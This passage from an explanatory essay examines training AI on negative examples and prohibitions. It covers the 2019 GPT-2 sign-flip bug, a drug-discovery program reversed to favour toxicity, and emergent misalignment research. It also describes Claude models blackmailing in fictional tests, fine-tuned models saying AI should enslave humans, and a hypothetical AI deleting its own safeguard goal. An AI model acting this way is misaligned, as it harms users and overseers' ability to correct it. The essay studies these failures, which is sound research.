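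The table shows the percentage of test problems that the larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, solved in one attempt and the percentage it solved at least once in 256 attempts. MATH is a large set of competition problems, and AIME 2025 is a harder competition. PPO is a standard training algorithm that uses both kinds of solution.

| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME, 1 attempt | AIME, 256 attempts |
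|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with right solutions at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong solutions alone improved the model's single-attempt accuracy on MATH almost as much as PPO did, and it didn't reduce the number of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts. Training on right solutions alone did reduce that number, because the model concentrated too heavily on solutions it had already found. The AIME results are less certain than they look, since the competition has only 30 problems and the difference between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

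The contrast was even sharper in the smaller model, Qwen3-4B. It has a mode in which it reasons at length before answering, and the researchers trained it with that mode off. Training on wrong solutions raised its MATH score to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it gets with the mode on, while training on right solutions didn't improve the score.

These gains are possible because the model could already produce good answers. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could solve 96.9% of the MATH problems given 256 attempts at each. The training mainly had to make it produce the right solution in fewer attempts.

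Zhu and colleagues explain how penalties achieve this. A language model gives every possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. If it picks a word with probability p and the solution is wrong, training lowers that word's score in proportion to p(1 − p). It also raises the score of each other word in proportion to p times the other word's probability.

Suppose Alice has three apples, buys two and gives one away, and a model is asked how many she has left. It gives a probability of 50% to 4, 30% to 6, 19% to 5 and 1% to 9. If it answers 6 and gets a penalty, the score for 6 falls by 0.21 and the score for 4 rises by 0.15, while the other scores rise by much less. This raises the probability of 4 from 50% to 56%. The correct answer gains the most because it already had the highest probability.

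If the correct answer had been 9, the same penalty would mostly have strengthened 4, which is also wrong. This hardly matters in mathematics, because the program will penalise 4 as soon as the model tries it.

### Why values may be different

Zhu and colleagues trained only on wrong solutions, but the program that marked them could catch every wrong answer because it had some way to recognise the right one. When a problem has one correct answer, marking every other answer wrong identifies it. But nobody can mark every unacceptable way of writing a letter or treating a patient, and some of the unmarked responses will be terrible.

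Penalties also make the responses a model is already likely to give more likely. That helps if the model has learned mathematics from good textbooks, but what it has learned about how AI systems behave may be much worse. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional tests. They concluded that the safety training, mostly ordinary chats, had not covered such situations. The models relied instead on expectations from their original training data, which probably included science fiction about AIs that misbehave. Penalising one kind of misconduct in such a model could make another kind more likely.

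Reward models pose a further difficulty because their scores have no natural zero dividing good responses from bad ones. Developers often subtract a batch's average score from each response's score, so the same response can count as good in a weak batch and bad in a strong one. Zhu and colleagues could cleanly separate right from wrong only because their program labeled each response independently of the others.

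Their method has limits even in mathematics. Performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps of training on wrong answers alone, but not when they gave right answers a small weight. They also tested the method mainly on Qwen models, which are unusually good at reasoning, and only with labels of right or wrong.

### Training only on rejected responses

An earlier experiment did concern values. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) pointed out that many of the responses annotators preferred were harmful, just less so than the alternative. They therefore kept only the rejected responses, for about 14,000 prompts.

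Simply making the rejected responses less likely didn't work well. Their method also had the model write eleven responses of its own to each prompt, with instructions that included moral guidance, and trained it to favour those responses over the rejected ones. These are the results for Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, as scored by two reward models:

| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
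|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 |
| Making rejected responses less likely | 1.21 | −12.01 |
| The new method without the model's own responses | −0.91 | −13.49 |
| The new method without the added instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 |
| The full method | −4.27 | −13.17 |
| A standard method with 23 times as many human labels | −3.16 | −13.28 |

The full method reduced harmfulness more than the standard one, which learned from both preferred and rejected responses. This supports the claim that human rejections contain a lot of useful information. But nearly all of the improvement disappeared without the added instructions, so the method also depended on examples of good behaviour, which came from the model instead of human annotators.

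Duan and colleagues also added better examples, chosen with the help of GPT-4o, when training another model. Harmfulness barely changed, from −15.13 to −15.35, while helpfulness rose from −2.16 to 0.78. These results fit Cheng's view that prohibitions can provide much of a model's safety but not its helpfulness.

### Teaching reasons and good conduct

Cheng's other main example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model criticises and revises its responses using a written list of principles. Cheng describes the list as mostly negative, which may have been fair in 2022 but doesn't fit the current version. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules". When Anthropic announced the document, it said that it keeps absolute prohibitions for a few especially dangerous kinds of behaviour because rules are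 more predictable and easier to test. It also said that models can apply rules badly in situations nobody anticipated.

Kutasov and colleagues' experiments support this approach. In each test, a model had a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declined similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the AI in the transcripts also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

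Training on material that was much less similar also worked. In one data set, users faced ethical dilemmas and the AI gave them careful advice. Training on it matched the best result from the imitation tests with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did better on a broader set of alignment tests. In another experiment, training on both documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AIs behaving well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and had nothing to do with blackmail.

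These experiments don't directly compare positive with negative training, because every data set consisted of good examples and no model learned from penalties alone. They do show that a model can learn to avoid a particular wrong without being given a list that includes it, and that even many examples of avoiding it may teach little if they leave out the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and they tested only Anthropic's models.

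### Inferring prohibitions from behaviour

People also reveal prohibitions through what they don't do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as using demonstrations of experts' behaviour to infer the constraints they implicitly follow. It resembles inverse reinforcement learning, but the learner usually knows the reward and must infer the constraints.

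Suppose a kitchen robot knows that it should clear the table quickly. The quickest way is to throw the plates into the sink, but the people it watches always carry them. They are giving up speed for some reason, so throwing plates is probably forbidden. The method in Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, turns this reasoning into a procedure:

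1. Train an agent to get as much reward as it can under the current guess about the constraint.
2. Find the constraint that most penalises the agent's behaviour compared with the expert's.
3. Retrain the agent under the new constraint and repeat.

A learner that sees an expert do only one task may forbid everything the expert didn't do. Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze where an agent could pass through the walls but wasn't supposed to. After learning from just one of ten routes, the model inferred extra walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten. It approximately recovered the maze after learning from all of them.

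Recovering a constraint exactly is much harder. As with rewards, a model can't learn from demonstrations about constraints in situations the expert never enters. Kim and colleagues' condition for exact recovery requires as many suitably different tasks as there are combinations of situation and action, and the constraint must reduce the expert's reward in every task. An environment with 1,000 situations and ten actions in each would need 10,000 tasks. They argue that exact recovery is usually unnecessary, because an agent can be about as safe as the expert without it.

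The learner also needs to know the reward. A patient who refuses an operation may have an absolute rule against it or may just expect to dislike the result. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that researchers therefore usually assume the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits the behaviour. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) proved that safety constraints can also reduce how precisely behaviour determines the reward. For example, someone who always drives at exactly the speed limit probably wants to go faster, but you can't tell how much they want to.

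Even a perfectly learned constraint may not identify what people were trying to avoid. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider a driver avoiding trees. A careful driver never hits a tree or gets into a position where hitting one is inevitable. Forbidding only the crash leads to the same driving as forbidding all those positions, so the learner can't tell which rule the driver follows. They proved that, under idealised conditions, the learner recovers the full set of positions where a crash has happened or is inevitable, which depends on the car. If the learner applied the same constraint to a car with worse brakes, it would stop too late, even though the trees and the driver's dislike of hitting them hadn't changed.

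Researchers have been reducing the need for unsafe data. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) combined safe demonstrations with computed examples of behaviour that was probably unsafe. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026), Zhang, Chou and Chiu use a system that learns how its surroundings work from safe demonstrations alone. It then imagines small changes to what the expert did that would have earned more reward, and treats them as probably forbidden. In simulated robot tasks, this was safer than earlier methods that also learned from a fixed set of data. But the imagined behaviour stays close to the demonstrations, so the system learns where the forbidden region begins and very little about what lies deep inside it.

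### A boundary is not a ranking

All these methods mainly learn a boundary between what is acceptable and what isn't. Qadri and colleagues' constraint, for instance, has only two values, one for safe and one for unsafe. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes networks that give behaviour a score between 0 and 1, but the score estimates whether the behaviour is allowed. A low score means high confidence that the behaviour is forbidden, so scratching a car could score as low as killing its driver.

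Suppose the fictional patient accepts full recovery, an ordinary day and a day of moderate pain, and rejects painless death and months of agony. Twelve rankings of the five outcomes fit these choices, and half of them put painless death last. A utility of −20 for agony fits as well as −2,000. If the patient rejected ten outcomes, those ten alone could be ordered in more than three million ways. Someone looking for the worst outcome could rule out the accepted ones, but would need another source, such as the language model's original training, to tell which rejected outcome is worst.

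More rejections of the usual kind wouldn't teach a model much about what people fear most. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding that models learn much more from near misses than from random errors. A developer who wanted to train efficiently would therefore collect near misses, which reveal the least about the worst outcomes.

A plain boundary between acceptable and unacceptable options doesn't show which unacceptable options are worse. That ranking matters when every available option is unacceptable, or when a small chance of something terrible is worth taking. OpenAI addresses this by penalizing worse violations more heavily, and its newer models' remaining failures were less severe. But someone has to judge which violations are worse to set those penalties, so the training then includes some of the ranking.

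The risks people reject can also reveal the ranking. The fictional patient would trade an ordinary day for a likely full recovery if the chance of painless death was at most one in five, or if the chance of months of agony was at most one in fifteen. As in the argument from risk, these limits show how bad each outcome is. If a hospital published the highest acceptable risk of each complication for the same benefit, it would also reveal their ranking from least bad to worst.

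## What happens when a model of value is reversed

A ranked list of complications that helps doctors decide what to avoid could also help someone who wanted to hurt patients decide what to cause. In principle, flipping the sign of the scores is enough to switch from one use to the other. Engineers have reversed a scoring system this way at least twice, once by accident and once on purpose, and both times it produced coherent bad results instead of noise.

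### The 2019 sign error

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue book passages in a "positive and happy" way. Raters saw four possible continuations and picked the best. The researchers fitted a reward model to those choices, then trained GPT-2 to score highly on it. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), 5,000 such choices were enough for raters to prefer the new model's text to the original's 88% of the time.

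A model trained only to score highly may end up writing strange text that the reward model happens to like. To prevent this, the researchers added a penalty, known as the KL penalty, for moving away from the way the original model wrote. The ideal result of this training gives continuation y of passage x a probability proportional to

ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where ρ is the original model's probability, r is the score and β sets the strength of the penalty.

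During one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals apparently cancelled out for the penalty, so training pushed the model towards low scores while still keeping it close to natural language. Some made-up numbers show why that matters:

| Continuation | Original probability | Score divided by β | After normal training | After the sign error |
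|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 20% | 3 | 83% | 0.04% |
| Neutral | 79.9% | 0 | 17% | 3.5% |
| Sexually explicit | 0.1% | −10 | 1 in 100 million | 96.5% |
| Gibberish | 1 in a trillion | −12 | almost never | 1 in 140 million |

Gibberish has the lowest score here, so a search with no penalty would produce it, much as Christian and colleagues' searches for the lowest-scoring answers produced broken code. With the penalty, gibberish is too improbable to be selected, so the model produces the worst thing it might plausibly write.

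The real model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the passage it was given was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a training run, just as workers on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line.

Ziegler and colleagues called the result "maximally bad output", but it was bad by the standard of their own instructions. These told raters to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. Hardly anyone would put an explicit paragraph among the worst things that could happen to them. The reversed training produced this kind of text because the researchers had written a rule against it. Arbital uses the term "shalt-not backfire" for the general problem that telling a system what to avoid brings its design closer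 to one that seeks it.

The raters may even have improved the reward model's coverage of low-scoring responses. In one version of the method, they kept judging the model's latest text while it trained, and the reward model kept learning from their answers. If this run worked that way, the raters would have compared increasingly explicit passages with one another, rather than the increasingly good responses they would normally see.

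A forum post, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, connects the incident with fears of AI outcomes worse than death. Its author had assumed such outcomes would require something like a "negative miracle". The bug shows that a sign error can get into real training code and go unnoticed for a whole run. But the reward model had learned only about short continuations of stories, so reversing it could produce only bad stories.

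### A drug-discovery program in reverse

The deliberate reversal involved software that proposes new molecules as possible drugs and marks down any it predicts to be toxic. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes how Collaborations Pharmaceuticals made the software reward predicted toxicity instead, while preparing a talk on misuse for an arms control conference. Within hours, the software had generated 40,000 molecules it rated highly toxic, including a known nerve agent. The researchers said they had never before considered that it could be misused.

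Nobody made any of the molecules, so *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug discovery, says the exercise showed only how easily someone could redirect the software. Nobody has tested whether the new molecules are as toxic as predicted, but a known nerve agent appeared among the results, which suggests that the predictions were not nonsense.

The software could find poisons because its developers had given it information about toxicity so that it could avoid toxic molecules. If it had scored molecules only on how well they treated a disease, reversing that score would have favoured molecules that don't treat the disease, most of which are presumably just useless. A hospital program that encodes only that full recovery is best has the same limitation. If someone reversed it, it would avoid full recovery but would have no basis for ranking agony above an ordinary day.

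The company also reversed only one part of the software. The rest presumably kept the results looking like real molecules, just as the penalty kept GPT-2's text looking like real English. Yudkowsky's argument is about a complete reversal, but a partial one may be more dangerous in practice because the parts that still work keep the results realistic.

Toxicity is much simpler than human values, and a system can learn to predict it with almost no information about what people want. So the case supports the claim that a model of something bad is easy to misuse, but not that a model of what people want always contains a model of something bad.

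### The alignment paradox

The drug software had a separate component for toxicity, which made it easy to reverse. In their column in Communications of the ACM, Robert West and Roland Aydin suggest that alignment training may create something similar inside a language model. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Knowing what is good requires knowing what is bad, and vice versa.
2. Alignment training gives a model a sharper sense of good and bad, and separates this contrast from everything else the model has learned.
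3. A contrast that stands apart is easier to invert without changing the model's other behaviour.
4. So better-aligned models may be easier to turn against the values of the people who trained them.

West and Aydin call this the AI alignment paradox. The first premise is well supported if "knowing" means telling good from bad. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on multiple-choice questions about how an AI should behave. The model picked the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when instructed to indicate what a misaligned AI would choose. However, the researchers deliberately made the bad answers obvious, so the test didn't require judging which of two terrible things was worse.

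The second and third premises are claims about how training changes a network. GPT-5.2's results don't test them, because a model with much less alignment training might have done just as well. The column illustrates the premises with a diagram in which good and bad internal states overlap in a weakly aligned model and form separate groups in a strongly aligned one. West and Aydin also cite earlier research, including one paper that they say provides both theoretical and empirical evidence. But they report no experiment of their own, and they ask other researchers to formalise the paradox and investigate it systematically.

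A direct test would give copies of one model different amounts of alignment training and then measure how hard each copy was to turn.

Even if the paradox is real, a model turned against its makers' values would not necessarily pursue what they fear most. West and Aydin use "misalign" to mean realigning a model to opposing values, and their main example is making a chatbot defend Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Nearly all people on opposite sides of a war would still rank months of agony below an ordinary day.

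### Emergent misalignment

The most relevant experiments since then concern an effect that Jan Betley and colleagues reported in February 2025 and called emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers.

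Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. So the model's behaviour seemed to depend on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions and not just on the code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with bad advice on health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, among other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. In something close to a deliberate repeat of the 2019 bug, they also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers instead of accurate ones. Each training run rewarded only inaccuracy in one subject, but for many of the subjects, the model became misaligned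 more broadly.

These experiments also bear on the alignment paradox. If alignment training made models easier to invert, models without it should be less affected, but the results mostly point the other way:

| Training | Comparison | More misaligned afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Qwen before and after alignment training | The model without it |
| Wrong answers to imitate | GPT-4o with and without safety training | About equal |
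| Rewards for wrong answers | o3-mini with and without safety training | The model without it |

The first row comes from Betley and colleagues, who warn that misaligned answers were hard to separate from insecure code in that test. The other two come from Wang and colleagues. None of the comparisons varied the amount of alignment training step by step, and models might already distinguish clearly between good and bad before alignment training starts. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that better alignment makes a model more fragile. Capability seems to matter more. Emergent misalignment was nearly absent in weaker models and rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1, although these models also differed in other ways.

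### Directions and characters

Researchers have looked for the cause inside the models. A language model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Some directions in that space correspond to traits such as sarcasm, and moving the point along the sarcasm direction makes the model more or less sarcastic.

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after training on bad data and found ten directions in that activity that strongly influenced misalignment. They named the strongest the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active in quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model's activity made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activity suppressed the misalignment. Several of the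 other directions were related to sarcasm.

Their explanation is that a model learns from its original training text to imitate many characters, including bad ones. Fine-tuning that rewards insecure code strengthens a bad character, because such a character is more likely to write that code, and the character's other habits become more likely too. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) defend a general version of this idea, in which later training brings out and refines one of the characters a model has already learned.

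Other researchers have found support for this:

- Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the source of similar directions in four models and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Pushing along single directions produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.
- Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a group of such directions in a model before any bad training. Blocking them during training cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the untouched model raised it to as much as 45.4%. However, blocking them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself.
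- *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the ideas of both a single direction and an evil character. They used the model's internal activity before the bad training to measure how similar 822 prompts were to the training data. The less similar a prompt was, the less evil the trained model's answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73. Models that were simply instructed to be evil did not consistently show this pattern.

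Li and colleagues also tried to correct a model trained on bad medical advice by removing a misalignment direction. Removing the model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing one taken from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. Rewriting the training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, without changing its content roughly halved the effect.

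The size of the effect is uncertain too. Nadaf notes that the original rate of 20% fell to 6% on a broader set of 48 questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that measured rates change substantially with the judge and threshold. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that some apparent recoveries from misalignment were due to the length of the training answers.

Li and colleagues' results are strong evidence against a complete change of character that affects every answer equally, but weaker evidence against a change that varies with the situation. A model might be more likely to act like a villain in conversations that resemble the ones in which it learned to do so.

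### Inverted values or a learned villain

A model with inverted values would behave differently from either kind of villain. Given the fictional patient's five outcomes, it would always choose months of agony. It would also assist anyone who asked for help hurting people.

The models in these experiments don't behave as if one scale of values had simply changed sign. Betley and colleagues report that models trained on insecure code usually still refuse openly harmful requests, and they describe the misconduct as not directed at any goal. Even GPT-4.1 gave acceptable answers about half the time. The kind of misconduct also depends on the training data. Models trained on insecure code more often talk about control and invading privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often give harmful advice. Pushing a model towards the "toxic persona" led it to recommend more crimes but not to make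 more factual errors.

The answers are also often clichés. When a user needed money quickly, a GPT-4o model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. These suggestions are bad, but they sound like a crime film, and a system searching for the worst outcome for the user would have found something much worse.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that strengthening some of the directions that become less active in misaligned models made those models behave well again. Pushing the original model the opposite way had only a limited effect for many of the best of these directions, though it should have made the model misaligned if good and bad were two ends of one internal scale. The "toxic persona" and similar directions, however, could both cause and suppress misalignment. So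 a model's good conduct seems to depend partly on features whose opposite isn't malice, and reversing them mostly removes a protection.

Emergent misalignment is therefore better described as a learned villain persona than as inverted values. This is only partly reassuring, because stories about villains contain a lot of information about what people fear. The experiments measure how misaligned an answer is, but don't test whether the model can identify the worst outcome. Researchers could offer these models choices between two terrible outcomes, such as painless death and months of agony, and see whether they consistently pick the worse one.

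### Scores, policies and directions

"Reversing a model" can mean different things, and not all of them lead to the worst outcome:

| What someone reverses | What it leads to |
|---|---|
| A reward model's scores | Whatever scores lowest, if something searches for it |
| A policy, meaning a model's own choices | The responses the model is least likely to give |
| An internal direction | More or less of one trait |

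Of these, only a reward model contains an explicit ranking from best to worst. In both real reversals, a search process then looked for the lowest-ranked items, and how bad the results were depended on what the scores covered.

Reversing a policy usually reveals much less than reversing a model of value. A language model's least likely replies are random strings of characters, which are improbable because they aren't language, not because people would hate them.

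An internal direction doesn't end at a worst outcome either. Pushing a model further along the "toxic persona" direction makes its answers more villainous at first and eventually incoherent. Wang and colleagues therefore limited how hard they pushed, so that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. The model may describe something terrible along the way, but it isn't comparing outcomes to find the one people would rank last.

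Conversely, a system can search for the worst outcome without having a villainous character. The drug software had no persona, and a program using the patient's utility function would need only one wrong sign to recommend months of agony instead of full recovery.

### Threats

Someone can also misuse knowledge of disvalue without bringing about the outcome, by threatening to. Suppose a criminal demands that the fictional patient go through a day of moderate pain, which is 3 points worse than an ordinary day. If the patient refuses, the criminal will carry out a threat with probability p. A patient who maximises expected utility should give in if

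3 < p × (8 − u(threatened outcome))

If the threat is painless death, the patient loses 8 points if the criminal carries it out, so the patient should give in only if p is above 37.5%. If the threat is months of agony, the loss is 28 points, and the patient should give in if p is above about 11%. A criminal who knows that the patient would hate agony more than death can therefore get the same result with a much less believable threat.

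A criminal doesn't need a model of a patient's values to know that agony is bad, so a general model of human preferences would add little to the threats they could already make. A model of one particular person could add much more, such as which relative they would do anything to protect. Data about what frightens someone could also be quite a good guide to what would make them obey, even though it is a poor guide to what they rank lowest. A patient who is terrified of needles might give in to a threat of an injection, despite considering injections a very minor harm.

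Yudkowsky's version of the problem on Arbital concerns threats made to the AI itself. Suppose an AI has an exact copy of the human value function V and acts on it. A threat to hurt people would then influence the AI, even though it can't feel pain. The most effective threat would be to bring about whatever V ranks lowest, so anyone who wanted something from the AI would have a reason to prepare the outcome people would hate most. If the AI ever refused, someone might carry out the threat.

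The same calculation applies to an AI acting for the patient. With the patient's true utilities, the AI would give in to a threat of agony at an 11% chance. If it scored agony at 0, the same as death, it would give in only above 37.5%, and a criminal would have no reason to threaten agony instead of death. This error made a program accept a dangerous treatment in the argument from risk, but here it protects the patient.

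This argument is theoretical, and it applies only if the threatener is powerful enough to carry out the threat and the AI gives in. If an AI never gave in to threats, and everyone knew it, nobody could gain anything by threatening the patient, however accurately the AI scored agony. Yudkowsky worries about an AI whose designers aren't certain they have built it never to give in.

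## Can knowledge of the worst be left out?

If an AI's goals contained no information about the outcomes people would hate most, a sign error could not make it pursue them, and nobody could use those goals to work out the most effective threat. To this end, Yudkowsky proposes on Arbital the principle that an early AI's design should be far from any design that would bring about a fate worse than death. Roughly, "far" means that many things would have to go wrong to get from one to the other.

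### Why only fates worse than death

Yudkowsky doesn't ask designers to keep the same distance from ordinary catastrophes, such as an AI killing everyone, because he doubts that they can. An AI powerful enough to save the world could also destroy it if its safeguards failed. Most simple goals would lead such an AI to kill people even if it had no interest in them, for example by turning the planet into paperclips. Designers can only try to prevent the errors that would cause such a catastrophe. Yudkowsky compares this to building a calculator that adds 17 and 17. Its design is very close to one that gives −34, but we just try to make sure it works.

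Keeping people alive in agony is a much narrower target, because an AI would have to single out that outcome from all the others. Designers may therefore be able to stay far from every design that singles it out. Yudkowsky thinks this is worth doing even if the risk is already tiny, because the outcome would be so bad. The downside of this precaution depends on what the AI has to do without.

### Making a harmless event the worst outcome

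One design keeps V, the human value function, and adds to the AI's goals an outcome that scores even lower than anything in V. Yudkowsky's example is a piece of paper with a particular very long number written on it. Suppose the fictional patient's AI scores this paper at −1,000, far below the −20 for months of agony. If a fault reversed all the scores, the paper would become the best possible outcome, and the AI would produce it instead of agony.

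Yudkowsky describes this design to reject it. Nobody would write that number by chance. The paper would appear only if a fault reversed the AI's scores or someone used the paper as a threat, and both could happen only because the AI's goals mention it. An AI that could rewrite its own goals would therefore have reason to delete the mention. Suppose the paper has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing if the AI keeps the mention and a one in a million chance if the AI deletes it. By its current scores, the AI would lose 1 point on average by keeping the mention and 0.001 by deleting it, so it would remove its own protection.

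Designers could instead choose an event that would sometimes happen anyway. The AI would then always have something to prevent, and a reason to have its future versions keep preventing it. But the event has to be worse than agony without diverting the AI from its other work. If the event scored −1,000, the AI would give up 10 points, the whole difference between full recovery and painless death, to remove a 1% chance of it. Preventing the event must therefore take very few resources.

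The design also protects against only one kind of fault. If a fault reversed the scores for everything except the paper, the AI would still avoid the paper but would pursue agony.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann quotes a design by Stuart Armstrong in which the lowest-scoring outcome isn't terrible. It gives one excellent outcome a score of 1, another excellent outcome −1 and everything else 0. For the patient, these might be full recovery in a blue room and full recovery in a green room. Reversing the scores would only change the colour of the room. But if recovery were impossible, an ordinary day and months of agony would both score 0, and the AI would have no reason to choose the ordinary day.

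Another version keeps the whole ranking. Designers rescale the utilities to lie between 0 and 1, then multiply them by a switch that the AI can set to 1 or −1. A normal AI sets the switch to 1 and looks for the highest utility. A reversed AI sets it to −1, which cancels the reversal, so it also looks for the highest utility. However, the switch adds a new risk, because a normal AI would look for the lowest utility if the switch stuck at −1.

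### Surrogate goals

Baumann's own proposal is to redirect threats toward something harmless by giving the AI a surrogate goal, an extra goal that matters to nobody else, such as preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. A criminal who wants something from the AI can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening the patient. The AI may still give in, so the proposal doesn't stop extortion. But if the AI refuses and the criminal carries out the threat, the patient is unharmed.

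For this to work, the surrogate has to meet several conditions:

- It must be rare, so that the AI doesn't waste effort on it when nobody is making threats.
- It must be unrelated to the original goal, so that a criminal can't violate both with one act.
- Criminals must believe that the AI really cares about it.
- It should make threats neither more nor less attractive. If it made them less attractive, criminals might punish the AI for adopting it, and they would aim the punishment at what the AI originally cared about.

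The last condition is hard to meet because the AI doesn't know each criminal's circumstances. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, models a threatener who privately knows how much they would lose by carrying out each threat, for example through damage to their reputation. If making the sphere would cost a criminal $100, but they happen to have a way of hurting the patient for $20, they will probably still threaten the patient. The AI could attract more threats to the sphere by giving in to them more readily, but that would also make extortion more profitable.

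Yudkowsky's objection applies here too, since an AI might want to delete the surrogate goal to avoid threats against it. Baumann replies that the AI could also care about keeping its new goals, though he admits it isn't clear how to build this in. He also suggests that the problem disappears for an agent that chooses the best overall policy in advance instead of the best action at each moment. If the best policy includes taking threats against the sphere seriously, the agent will do so without changing its goals.

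The first experiments with surrogate goals in language models are recent. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens a model's user. In one, a rival will spend $100 on negative advertising unless the user leaves the local market. In the surrogate version, the rival threatens to burn $100 instead. The model should give in to both threats equally often.

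Simply instructing the models to do this worked poorly. Fine-tuning worked best, closely followed by a three-step method: the model checks whether there is a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and answers the translation without seeing the original. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the three-step method because it has fewer side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. But GPT-3.5 often refused to translate the threats, so the method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

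The models were fairly old, and their only choices were to give in or refuse. A real target might run its own advertisements in response, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be. The experiments didn't test whether a threatener would switch to the surrogate.

A surrogate goal also doesn't remove knowledge of the worst. The model has to care about the surrogate as much as about the original harm, so it needs to know how bad the original harm is. In the three-step method, the model even writes out the original threat before responding.

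### Approved side effects and a single label

Yudkowsky prefers to leave most human values out of an early AI's goals. The AI would have a limited task and would avoid every side effect except the kinds its operators had approved. An AI making a vaccine might have approval to use electricity and certain chemicals. It would avoid both torturing people and repainting the building because nobody had approved either. If a fault reversed its goals, it might cause enormous damage and kill everyone, but it would have no reason to prefer agony to death.

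This approach also makes the AI avoid good side effects that nobody thought to approve, much as the cautious robot avoided harmless unfamiliar terrain. It may be acceptable for making a vaccine, but it would work much less well for running a hospital, where nearly every treatment has side effects and whether they are acceptable depends on the patient.

Yudkowsky suggests that when a system learns from labelled examples, people use one label for death and everything worse. The labels would then mark both painless death and months of agony as outcomes to avoid, without showing which is worse. He warns that some subtle problems would remain. One may be that trained networks seldom give identical scores to everything with the same label. A network might apply the label to months of agony with more confidence than to a peaceful death, and so score agony lower. Reversing the scores would then favour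 agony, even though the labels did not distinguish between the two.

### When every option is bad

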